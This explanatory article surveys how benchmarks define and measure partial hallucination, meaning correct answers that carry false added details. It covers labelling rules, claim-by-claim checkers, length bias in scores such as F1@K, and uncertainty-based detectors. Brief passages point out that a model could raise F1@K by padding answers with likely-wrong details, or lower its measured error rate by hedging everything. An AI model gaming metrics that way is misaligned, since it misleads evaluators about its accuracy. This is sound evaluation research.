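# Partial hallucination in language model answers and its relation to response length

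## What counts as a partially hallucinated answer

A partially hallucinated answer is one in which a large language model correctly answers the question but adds something false or unsupported. The addition is often a date, a figure or a name. For example, a model asked who founded a company may name the right founder but add the wrong founding year.

Hallucination, the broader term, means fluent output with no basis in fact or in the material at hand. Language models write by repeatedly picking a likely next word, and no step checks whether the resulting statement is true. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) lists the different things researchers measure hallucination against: a source text, real-world facts, and an instruction. Most cases are called either factual hallucination, which contradicts real-world facts, or faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the source or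 the question. If a user pastes in a company report and asks for a summary, a profit figure that appears nowhere in the report is unfaithful, even if it happens to be right.

Alansari and Luqman (2026) use both terms in *HalluScore*, a set of 827 Arabic questions that they put to 17 models. The questions came without any document, so faithfulness means keeping to the question, and annotators mark an answer as unfaithful when it misreads what the user wanted. They also distinguish hallucination from other kinds of error. A wrong answer is a hallucination if the model states it confidently, but only an error if the model expresses uncertainty. "I don't know" is never counted as a hallucination.

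### The HalluScore labelling rule

Annotators for HalluScore begin with the core answer, the part of the response that directly answers the question. If the core is wrong and the model states it as fact, they label the response a hallucination. If the core is right, they label the response "no hallucination" and then read the rest. If the rest contains anything false or unsupported, they keep the label but record those exact words as the hallucinated span.

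A response is partially hallucinated if its core answer is correct but it also states at least one false or unsupported detail as fact. An added detail is any factual statement beyond the core answer, whether true or false, so adding detail is not a fault in itself. A hallucination rate computed from the main label does not count partial hallucinations.

*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 4,000 Arabic questions with answers from a single model, uses the opposite rule. Its annotators judge the complete response and label it a "hallucination" if any claim is incorrect, fabricated, unsupported or misleading, even when the main answer is right. They then mark only the erroneous words. If an otherwise correct answer contained a wrong date, both teams would mark much the same words but give the answer opposite labels. The 1,789 responses labelled as hallucinations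 (44.7 percent) therefore include both answers whose main claim is wrong and answers with errors only in the details.

Both rules are defensible. The HalluScore label records whether the user got what they asked for, while the HalluTruthQA-4K label records whether the whole text is safe to repeat. Pooling the two collections can make the labels inconsistent. For *Halluscoring 2026*, a competition for hallucination detectors, Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) combined both into one training set of 4,705 answers with a single yes-or-no label. They print both sets of guidelines and describe no relabelling of the partial case, so a right answer with a wrong date counts as clean if it came from HalluScore and as hallucinated if it came from HalluTruthQA-4K.

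High agreement within each team of annotators does not prevent a mismatch between the datasets, because each team applied its own rule consistently. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the HalluScore annotators reached at least 0.94 for every model and the HalluTruthQA annotators reached 0.92. The mismatch probably had little effect on the competition, because partial hallucinations make up at most a few percent of HalluScore's answers. The winning detector for unseen questions scored 94.13 on the mixed development data and 77.17 on a test set drawn only from HalluScore (out of 100, with 50 as chance). The organisers attribute this drop to harder questions, and the change of rule contributed little at most.

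### One question, five answers

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, uses a different kind of label. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced it with instructions for a second language model, which grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One example question in those instructions asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, with the reference answer "Malia and Sasha". Here are five possible responses and the labels they would receive.

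| Response | Two-way label, HalluScore rule | Two-way label, HalluTruthQA-4K rule | Three-way label, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malia and Sasha." | No hallucination | No hallucination | Correct |
| "Malia and Sasha. Malia was born in 1998." (true) | No hallucination | No hallucination | Correct |
| "Malia and Sasha. Malia was born in 1996." (false) | No hallucination; span "1996" recorded | Hallucination; span "1996" marked | Unclear from the wording |
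| "Malia and Susan." | Hallucination | Hallucination | Incorrect |
| "I don't know." | No hallucination | No hallucination, by implication | Not attempted |

A two-way label puts refusals in the same class as perfect answers, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect score. The three-way label fixes this, but the response with the false birth year must still be grouped with either the good answers or the bad ones.

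The SimpleQA instructions are ambiguous about how to grade a response that names both daughters correctly but gives a wrong birth year. Their main test is that the response contains the important information in the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. The reference lists only the two names, so a wrong birth year doesn't contradict it. But a further clause allows hedging and guessing only if the response contains "no incorrect information". *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025) reprints the instructions with a model response that adds both daughters' birth dates and counts as correct. Those dates are true, so the example doesn't show how to grade a false one. The grader could detect a wrong year only from memory, since the reference doesn't give the right one.

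Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, looked for responses that this grader marks inconsistently. They had it mark each response ten times at a setting that makes its output highly variable, then read the responses on which the marks disagreed most. One recurring pattern was a correct answer with extra information. In their example, the question is about the governor of Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949. The response correctly names Sri Prakasa but says he served until 27 May 1950, a year after the end date in the question. Haas and colleagues rewrote the instructions so that the grader grades only the part of a response that directly answers the question.

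Other papers differ on whether a false addition makes a correct answer incorrect. The grader in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accepts any response that covers the reference answer and is instructed to ignore explanations. The SimpleQA grader in *Cortex* (2026) marks a response incorrect if it "adds a false claim". A response that gives the two names and then adds "1996" would pass with the first grader and fail with the second. Accuracy figures from such graders are comparable only for models that add little to their answers.

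### Grades between right and wrong

FreshQA, an older test introduced in *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023), gives each response two grades. It has 600 questions, many of them about facts that change over time. The relaxed grade depends only on the main answer, so hallucinated or outdated information is allowed if it does not significantly affect that answer. Under the strict grade, a response with any hallucination, "no matter how minor", gets no credit. When asked who won the biggest single-tournament payday in tennis history, one model correctly named Novak Djokovic but wrongly said the win was at the 2021 Australian Open. Its response passed under relaxed grading and failed under strict grading. Another response got the same two grades because it named Max Verstappen as the latest Formula 1 champion but added a long career history with several false statements, including a Formula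 Three title he never won.

Vu and colleagues propose measuring hallucination by the difference between a model's relaxed and strict scores. This difference is better treated as an upper limit on partial hallucination, because strict grading also fails responses for other reasons. One such response answered a question about the world's third most spoken native language with the list "1. Mandarin 2. Spanish 3. English" but did not explicitly state the answer. Another gave the right number of United Nations members but opened with a remark about the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ended. Vu and colleagues attribute most of the difference for ChatGPT and GPT-4 to outdated answers and refusals.

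Strict and relaxed grading can rank the same two methods differently. Vu and colleagues tried two ways of improving answers about events before 2022 from PaLM 540B, a Google model. One was to show the model a few solved examples, and the other was to have it write out its reasoning before answering. Under relaxed grading, written reasoning improved the score by 29.7 points and solved examples by 21.9. Under strict grading, solved examples improved it by 36.1 points and written reasoning by 26.9, because writing out the reasoning gave the model more chances to make false statements. Strict grading is nearly as repeatable as relaxed grading. Two of the researchers independently graded 100 responses and agreed on 96 percent of strict grades and 99 percent of relaxed ones.

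*CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for systems that look up documents before they answer, includes a grade between correct and incorrect. A "perfect" response answers correctly with no hallucinated content and scores 1. An "acceptable" response may contain "minor errors that do not harm the usefulness of the answer" and scores 0.5. A missing answer scores 0 and an incorrect one −1. Human graders applied this scale to five commercial systems and rated between 8.8 and 13.3 percent of each system's responses acceptable. That is roughly 14 to 18 percent of the useful responses (perfect and acceptable together).

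But usefulness is a different test from truth. An acceptable response might have a slightly inaccurate core, which the HalluScore definition excludes, and a response with a correct core but a seriously harmful false detail might be graded incorrect rather than acceptable. Evaluations also tend to drop the middle grade. The automatic version of CRAG's grading merges perfect and acceptable into one class, accurate, and *KERAG* (2025) does the same with its "correct" class. Readers then can't tell from the published score how many answers had minor errors.

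Scientists who check answers about their own work tend to class mixed answers as incorrect. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) built a list of error types from 68 questions and answers about published papers, then tested it with ten more scientists. The list puts "partially incorrect" answers, defined as a "mix of correct and incorrect information", under incorrect answers. Its closest match to partial hallucination is a sub-type in which the high-level concepts are right but the details are wrong. In one case, the system gave the percentage differences between two sets of measurements as less than 2 percent and as large as 16 percent, but the paper gave a range of 1 to 14. Eight of the ten scientists pointed out errors of this sub-type without prompting.

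The class is broader than partial hallucination because it also includes answers that contradict themselves or misunderstand the paper, and in those the core itself may be wrong. Invented citations are listed separately, under hallucinations, and the scientists were much worse at spotting them. Even the person who wrote the paper can miss an error in the added material. Only one of the ten caught a false citation detail unprompted, though several more did once they had a checklist.

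### Hard cases

The definition depends on the words "false or unsupported", which describe different faults. A reference text can support a claim, contradict it, or not address it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) give the two labelling criteria below in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Let $R$ be the reference and $c$ a claim in the answer, and let $R \models c$ mean that the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim. A label of 1 means hallucination.

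$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific, checkable and untrue}$$

The first criterion defines a hallucination as anything the reference does not support, while the second includes only contradictions and false specifics. "Malia and Sasha" is acceptable under both criteria, and the versions with 1996 and Susan contain hallucinations under both. The criteria give different results for the true birth year, 1998, which is a hallucination only under the first because it is not in the reference.

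That disagreement is large in practice. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers from three small models, had a person label them by the factual criterion, and compared those labels with the verdicts of language models acting as judges. Of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the person had passed, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 when given faithfulness-style instructions and 40 when given factual-style ones. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 and 24 of the same answers, so the effect depends heavily on how a judge interprets an ambiguous instruction. When the researchers removed the elaboration from a set of answers, the rate of false alarms fell from 52.9 to 23.2 percent, which means that true added detail accounted for more than half of the false alarms in that set.

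Whether a true but unsourced detail counts as partial hallucination depends on the evidence used to check it. The answer is fully correct if it is checked against facts about the world in general, but partially hallucinated if the user wanted an answer from one document only, because that document doesn't support the detail. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness to the source is often the right target for summaries and for systems that answer from retrieved documents. A rate of partial hallucination is hard to interpret unless readers know which evidence the annotators used.

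Hedged errors are also hard to classify. Suppose the response reads "Malia and Sasha; I think Malia was born in 1996, but I'm not certain." The date is wrong, but the HalluScore criteria do not count a cautious statement as a hallucination, so the response is not partially hallucinated. The caution must be the model's own, however. Annotators treat phrases such as "many people believe" as factual hallucination, presumably because they repeat a falsehood without admitting doubt. SimpleQA is stricter about wrong statements. Its instructions, as *LiveNewsBench* (2026) reproduces them, count an incorrect statement as incorrect even with "i think" attached. Strict grading in FreshQA can penalise caution even about a true statement, as it did with the United Nations response, because the remark about the cutoff date left it unclear whether the number was still current. The HalluScore treatment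 fits the idea that a hallucinated detail is one stated as fact, but it also means that a model could lower its rate of partial hallucination by hedging everything, without getting any more dates right.

True statements can also combine to give a false impression. An answer might correctly name a company's founder, then add that she resigned in May and that profits collapsed in June. If both additions are true but the two events were unrelated, no single claim in the answer is false, yet many readers will believe that one caused the other. Annotators for HalluTruthQA-4K can flag this, because "misleading" is on their list of faults. FreshQA's graders can too, since extra information must not "reshape one's perception" of the main answer. Martin-Boyle and colleagues began with a code for misleading content but removed it, because they considered being misleading a consequence of many kinds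 of error and not an error type of its own. A definition based on stated details must also leave it out, so the founder answer would not count as partially hallucinated. This is a real gap in the definition, but an acceptable one, because it lets annotators mark words that they can check.

How graders treat a slightly wrong figure depends largely on whether it is the core answer or an addition. They have explicit rules for core answers, but the rules differ. SimpleQA requires a number to be right to the last significant figure of the reference. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (2026) reproduces this rule with a worked example in which "113k" is incorrect and the vaguer "around 100k" counts as not attempted. FreshQA rejected "over 20 books" for an author who had published 25. Haas and colleagues replaced the significant-figure rule with a stated range for each question, so that any longitude for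 Lilongwe between 33.7586 and 33.8022 is accepted. The new ranges alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

Added figures have no such range, because nobody wrote a reference answer for them, so published rates of partial hallucination depend on many individual decisions about how much error to allow. For example, one of the responses that confused the SimpleQA grader gave the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon's speed as 180 stars an hour, where the reference had 200. If that number appeared as an aside in an answer about where she worked, an annotator who required an exact match would record a partial hallucination, but one who allowed a 10 percent error would not.

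The definition does not work when a response has no single core. A student in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) described asking for information about a person and getting a detailed answer with dates, education and achievements, some of them wrong or made up. That request has no short reference answer, and every sentence of the biography responds to it, so none of the text is an addition to a core. In ordinary English, any partly false text could be called partially hallucinated, but the label would then fit nearly every long text a model writes, from a biography with one wrong date to one that is mostly invention. The Verstappen response was also long, but it had a core because the question had a short answer, and the career history was extra. For texts without a core, the useful measure is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports.

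## Checking an answer claim by claim

Calculating factual precision requires judging every claim in an answer, and a long answer can contain dozens. Researchers use language models for most of this work. One model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own. A search then retrieves evidence, a model judges each claim against it, and a formula calculates a score from the judgments.

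### The steps on one biography

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for biographies of set lengths. One biography, about 100 words long, describes Nisar Ahmad Kakru, an Indian judge. It covers his birth, his legal education and his posts on two high courts, and ends with praise for his commitment to justice.

A sentence stating that Kakru served as chief justice of the High Court of Andhra Pradesh from February 2010 to October 2011 can be split into three claims, which many papers call atomic facts: he held the post, he started in February 2010, and he left in October 2011. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit to check because they often mix truth and error. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found such a mixture in 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences. The model that splits the sentences must not correct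 errors, because they would then go undetected. The splitting prompt in *FactReasoner* (2025) forbids such corrections.

Models now split text into claims faithfully. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the answer. They also found three claims that the model had missed.

Making each claim self-contained is harder. The biography says that Kakru joined the Jammu and Kashmir High Court in 1997, but a splitter may return only "He was appointed in 1997". Nobody can check that claim without knowing who "he" is and what he was appointed to, so the model has to put back the names of Kakru and the court. Thirteen of the 410 claims still needed their surrounding text.

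The evidence comes either from a fixed source, such as Kakru's Wikipedia page, or from a web search on the claim. The judging model then decides whether that evidence supports the claim. In a 200-word version of the biography, GPT-4o wrote that Kakru became chief justice of Andhra Pradesh in 2009, which Zhao and colleagues mark as false. Checking claim by claim makes it possible to reject only the year and still accept Kakru's appointment as chief justice, whereas a sentence-level check would have to reject both.

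A rejected claim may still be true. Song, Kim and Iyyer (*VERISCORE*, 2024) had people compare 320 claims with Google results. The results contradicted only 9 claims and were inconclusive for 135. Most pipelines label both groups "unsupported", so most of the errors they count are claims without enough evidence to judge.

### Factual precision and F1@K

Let $T$ be the number of claims in an answer and $S$ the number that the evidence supports. Factual precision is

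$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

Min and colleagues average this over all the answers in which the model did not refuse. A model can therefore get a high score by saying very little. F1@K, a score that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024 with LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers, adds a recall term to prevent this. It sets a target of $K$ supported claims and combines precision with progress towards the target:

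$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

The score is zero if $S$ is zero. Excluding its praise, the short Kakru biography contains about a dozen checkable claims. Suppose the evidence supports 11 of 12 claims in that biography and 44 of 50 in a much longer one. The table uses $K = 26$, the value Song and colleagues set for biographies.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
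|---|---|---|
| Claims ($T$) | 12 | 50 |
| Supported claims ($S$) | 11 | 44 |
| Unsupported claims | 1 | 6 |
| Factual precision | 0.917 | 0.880 |
| Recall at 26 | 0.423 | 1 |
| F1@26 | 0.579 | 0.936 |

The short answer scores slightly higher on precision, but the long one scores much higher on F1@K, despite containing six times as many unsupported claims. Below the target, F1@K simplifies to $2S/(T+K)$. Adding one more claim raises the expected score whenever the chance that the evidence supports it exceeds $S/(T+K)$, which is half the current score. For the short answer that threshold is 29 percent, whereas raising precision would require a chance above 92 percent. A model trained to maximise F1@K would therefore gain by adding details that are more likely to be wrong than right, until it reached the target.

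Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs. In their tests, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged 8.6 sentences per answer and scored 43.5, while another averaged 16.0 sentences and scored 56.0. The researchers attribute the lower score to the shorter answers.

F1@K also depends on the choice of $K$. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims that the tested models produce on a type of task, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that changing the group of models used to calculate the median moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

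A single target is also the same for every question, though twenty-six claims may be far too many for a simple question and too few for a complicated one. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the target with a list of reference facts for each of 1,096 prompts, and measures recall as the share of the list that an answer contains. The facts come from well-rated human answers on Reddit or from verified claims in the answers of four strong models. This measure rewards relevant coverage, but for studying errors, precision and the number of unsupported claims are more informative when reported separately than when precision is combined with recall.

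### From FActScore to BAFE

Min and colleagues began with human checkers. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, had annotators correct a model's list of the claims in each biography, and had other annotators check each claim against English Wikipedia. This cost about $4 per answer. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88 to 96 percent of labels, depending on the system.

Their automatic version retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each claim is true or false. The best variant for each system came within two points of the score from human labels. Scores can be this close even when individual verdicts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Random verdicts came within 7.5 points for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, because its score from human labels was 42.5, which is close to 50. ChatGPT judged individual claims better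 than a smaller model did, but its overall scores were less accurate in some cases because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, and these didn't cancel out. An accurate average is enough to rank models, but finding the one wrong detail in an answer requires accurate verdicts on individual claims.

SAFE, the checker that Wei and colleagues published with LongFact, searches Google instead of relying on Wikipedia. It rewrites claims to be self-contained, removes those it classifies as irrelevant, and by default runs five searches for each remaining claim. Song and colleagues found that the relevance filter also removed claims worth checking. They objected that SAFE, like FActScore, extracts everything, including "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number".

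VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe an event or state with the details needed to identify it. The model reads each sentence with its neighbours, so it can resolve pronouns during extraction without a separate rewriting step. Three annotators compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments.

Zhao and colleagues built BAFE (Bi-Level Atomic Fact Evaluation) to make large experiments on length practical. It first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. Only claims that the page does not support go on to a second check, in which BAFE rewrites the claim to be self-contained and runs a single Google search. A claim that fails both checks counts as an error.

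To validate BAFE, three annotators with full internet access independently labelled 786 claims from biographies. Their agreement was substantial (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect), and the majority label counted as correct.

| Method | Evidence | Agreement with humans | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% | $0.021 | 0.67 minutes |
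| SAFE | Google, five searches per claim | 84.48% | $0.493 | 28.70 minutes |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed | 89.31% | $0.067 | 7.17 minutes |

BAFE agreed with human annotators more often than SAFE did and ran far fewer searches. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a Wikipedia page gives more context than search snippets, and that repeated searches mostly return duplicates or distracting text. FActScore's agreement was lower partly because it checks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, while the annotators could use any source.

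BAFE and the majority label differed on about 84 of the 786 claims, which is still a large disagreement for a study of small effects. Human labels are imperfect too. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students agreed on only 73 percent of 200 claims. Simple agreement can also make a checker look better than it is. If people label 90 percent of claims true, a program that labels every claim true will match them 90 percent of the time.

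### Newer checkers

Later work measures how well checkers catch unsupported claims, which are rarer. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports macro-F1, which weights the supported and unsupported classes equally, and the share of unsupported claims that a checker wrongly passes. The system, also called EAVer, is a single model trained to manage the whole process. It groups claims about the same person or event, judges a group directly if it is confident about every claim in it, and otherwise searches once for the group. It then writes a short note of the evidence, which it can reuse for related claims.

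The table gives results on FaStFact-Bench, a collection of long answers with human labels. The search counts are averages over this collection and another.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.88 | 64.58 | 47.39% |
| SAFE | 106.90 | 62.10 | 65.60% |
| VeriScore | 19.18 | 60.89 | 50.25% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.62 | 64.99 | 36.32% |
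| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | none | 72.21 | 42.11% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.14 | 74.05 | 35.87% |

*VeriFastScore* (2025) adapts VeriScore by using one trained model to extract and judge all the claims together. Claude Opus 4.8 without search had a higher macro-F1 than the four older pipelines with search, so the quality of the judge can matter more than the number of searches. The comparison did not include BAFE. Even EAVer accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims.

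Such mistakes shrink the measured difference between short and long answers. Let $e$ be the true share of unsupported claims, $f$ the share of these that the checker passes, and $a$ the share of supported claims that it rejects. The measured share is

$$e' = e(1-f) + (1-e)a$$

If $f$ and $a$ are the same at both lengths, the measured difference is the true difference in $e$ multiplied by $1-f-a$. With $f = 0.36$, as for EAVer, and an assumed $a = 0.10$, a doubling of $e$ from 5 to 10 percent would appear as a rise from 12.7 to 15.4 percent.

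In another audit, VeriScore was too strict, whereas in the EAVer comparison it was too lenient. Two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims that VeriScore had judged. Where the annotators agreed with each other, VeriScore was correct on 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. The two tests used different answers and different labels, so researchers cannot use either result to correct VeriScore's judgements in other studies. A study of length needs its own human check, with separate error rates for short and long answers.

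Researchers have also recently reconsidered how finely to split an answer. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts from whole sentences, because splitting can remove context that gives a claim its meaning. It builds a graph of the entities that each sentence links, and checks the sentence whole if the graph is connected and compact. Otherwise it checks the links individually, then rewrites any that remain uncertain and searches again. The method still gives only one verdict per sentence, so it is less suited to counting bad details: a sentence with a correct name and a wrong date fails as a whole.

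### How the faults distort a study of length

A true claim may be missing from the page used to check it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names Taylor Hackford as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's Wikipedia page supports this, but Flaherty's does not, so FActScore counts the claim as unsupported. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers. A short biography tends to cover basic facts that appear on the subject's own page, while a longer one has more room for films, colleagues and places described on other pages. Checking against one page therefore probably exaggerates any decline in precision with length.

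An ambiguous reference can make the checker reject a true claim or accept a false one. The checker may reject "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" because it cannot identify the film, or accept the claim because the search finds a different film he directed. Longer answers usually mention more people and events, which gives the checker more chances to confuse them.

Extracted claims can lose conditions as well as names. Liu and colleagues had four annotators examine 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to ordinary user questions, and 12.68 percent were incomplete. About half of these had lost a condition, and 38 percent had an ambiguous subject. In one case, the answer said that gold could lose 20 to 50 percent of its value if demand for jewellery disappeared, but the extracted claim left out the condition. VeriFact uses three models to flag such gaps and then repairs the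 claims. It also restores links of time and cause between sentences. SAFE missed about 1.2 such links per answer.

Trivial and repeated claims raise precision. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Core* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by stating ten times that he is human. They also trained models to write obvious or repetitive text, which easily exceeded 80 percent precision but conveyed no substantial knowledge. Their filter, Core, keeps only claims that do not imply one another and gives more weight to those that are hard to guess from obvious facts.

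Ordinary answers contain padding too. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of long answers. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points for biographies and by 11 to 15 for general instructions. These figures are upper limits because the filter also removed many relevant claims. If a model fills a longer answer with safe repetition, precision can stay level or rise while the number of false details grows. The splitter can also create repetition, so one good or bad sentence may count several times. For example, SAFE extracted four overlapping claims from one sentence about Longwood House, ranging from "is a place" to "is one of the best Napoleonic Museums in the world".

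Unverifiable statements usually have the opposite effect. The Kakru biography calls him distinguished and praises his commitment to legal reform, but no search can settle whether he deserves that praise. VeriScore is designed to skip such statements, while BAFE treats every statement as checkable. If longer answers contain more praise or interpretation, their BAFE precision may fall even though the model has made no more factual errors. VeriScore has a related weakness with complex claims. Song and colleagues found no evidence for or against a claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, because no single snippet mentioned both parts of the claim.

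True claims can also combine into a falsehood that none of these checkers is built to detect. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives an example of a paragraph that merges the lives of two men named Dick Hanley, an American football figure and a swimmer. Wikipedia supports each claim for one of the two men, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100 percent.

The order of events can mislead in the same way. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and rearranged the events to imply false causes. FActScore scored 50.45 at telling the original summaries from the altered ones, where guessing scores 50. GPT-4o mini, reading each text whole, scored only 64.23. The paper's method, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as each claim, and beat existing claim-by-claim methods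 by more than 8 points. Twelve claims form 66 pairs and 50 claims form 1,225, so a checker that ignores relations between claims probably misses more errors in longer answers.

BAFE addresses the reliance on one page and some of the ambiguous references. It does not filter out repeated or unverifiable claims or check how claims fit together. Since these faults bias the result in different directions, a decline measured with BAFE could be too large or too small.

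### What precision hides

Factual precision gives every claim the same weight, so it cannot distinguish a wrong core answer from a wrong added detail. Suppose a model is asked how many planets the solar system has and writes a paragraph containing 20 claims. Its precision is 95 percent if its only error is one planet's diameter, and also if its only error is saying there are nine planets. The first answer is partially hallucinated, while the second fails to answer the question correctly.

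Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. They had GPT-4o answer questions in a paragraph, then told it to falsify or remove the most important piece of information and change as little else as possible. In an answer about Geronimo, for example, "Apache" became "Sioux". For questions with a single answer, falsifying the key information lowered average FActScore precision only from 82.58 to 76.63 percent, and removing it left precision almost unchanged, at 82.75 percent.

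The drop is small mostly because these answers contained about 22 claims on average, so each claim was worth roughly 4.5 points. In an answer with 50 claims, one wrong claim lowers the score by only 2 points, even if it is the core answer. Adding correct details therefore makes a wrong core answer harder to detect from the score.

Wanner and colleagues propose having a model label each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question, without considering whether it is true. When the researchers falsified the key information, precision over the vital claims alone fell much further, from 72.81 to 48.73 percent. The share of answers with at least one unsupported vital claim rose from 45.03 to 89.53 percent.

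The same labels could help researchers count partial hallucinations by finding answers in which the evidence supports every vital claim but fails to support at least one of the others. The labels are too broad for this, because the model marked more than four claims per answer as vital, even for questions with a single answer. An answer with a correct core and one bad supporting detail could then count as a core failure, which may partly explain why 45 percent of the unaltered answers had an unsupported vital claim. To get a reliable count, researchers would need to judge the core answer separately before checking the added details.

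## Detecting the false detail without looking it up, and how length distorts the tests

Checking every claim against search results takes time, and some claims have no page to check them against. Other detectors use only the model that wrote the answer. They compare several of its answers to the same question, or use the probabilities and internal activations it computes while writing. These detectors measure the model's uncertainty, so they will miss a false detail that it generates with full confidence and may flag a true detail that it learned only weakly.

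### Resampling and comparing answers

SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, assumes that details a model learned in training stay the same from answer to answer, while invented ones vary. To check the earlier answer about Barack Obama's children, "Malia and Sasha. Malia was born in 1996," the program asks the model the same question several more times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. A second model then compares each sentence of the original with each new answer and scores it by the share of new answers that fail to support it. If the new answers repeat the names but give the birth year as 1998, 1997 and 1999, the sentence with the year scores high and the sentence with the names scores low.

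The method fails if the model gives the same wrong year every time. It also works poorly on details that the new answers leave out, since a missing birth year is no evidence for or against 1996. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the method with three new answers per response. The method flagged 71.9 percent of the responses that contained a hallucination, but about half of the responses it flagged contained none.

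Semantic entropy turns the same idea into a measure of how widely the answers are spread. A program samples several answers and groups them by meaning, so that "1998" and "She was born in 1998" count as one answer. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a separate language model decides. In the form that Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, set out, each group $c$ has a probability $p(c)$ and the score is

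$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

To apply this to a single claim, the program turns the claim into a question, such as "In what year was Malia Obama born?", and samples short answers to it. Suppose it samples ten and uses each group's share as its probability. If four answers give 1998, three give 1996 and three give 1997, the entropy is 1.09, close to the maximum for three groups. If nine give 1998 and one gives 1996, it is 0.33. But it is also 0.33 if nine give 1996 and one gives 1998, so the test can't distinguish a consistent mistake from knowledge. It also takes a lot of computation, because an answer with 50 claims would need 500 extra short answers.

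### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. A detector can use these numbers without sampling anything. For an answer of $L$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_L$, two common scores are

$$\text{sequence probability} = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_i \qquad \text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_i\right)$$

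A low probability at "1996" suggests that the model assigned other years nearly as much probability. But probabilities also fall wherever the model could phrase the same fact in several ways. After "Malia and Sasha.", the next sentence could start with "Malia", "The elder" or "They", and that choice has nothing to do with the birth year.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use only the first meaningful token of the answer. They take the 100 likeliest tokens at that point, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculate the entropy $H$. Confidence is then

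$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}$$

which is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. They tested this on 1,000 questions from each of two sets of short factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. First-token confidence averaged 0.820, slightly better than agreement in meaning among ten sampled answers (0.793) and much better than asking the model how confident it was (0.700).

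In the answer about the Obama children, though, the first token is part of "Malia", so the score measures the model's confidence in the core answer and contains almost no information about the year. Gabriel and Wang limit their findings to short answers and warn that the method misses confident falsehoods.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes each token. Santilli and colleagues collect answers, label each one right or wrong, and train a logistic regression probe on the activations at the last token of each answer. The probe then estimates the probability that a new answer is correct.

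Flagging an invented name as the model writes it requires a probe that scores every token, trained on answers in which someone has marked the invented names. The trained probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model already produces. If the probe flags a name, an application could stop the model mid-sentence or look the name up before showing it to the user.

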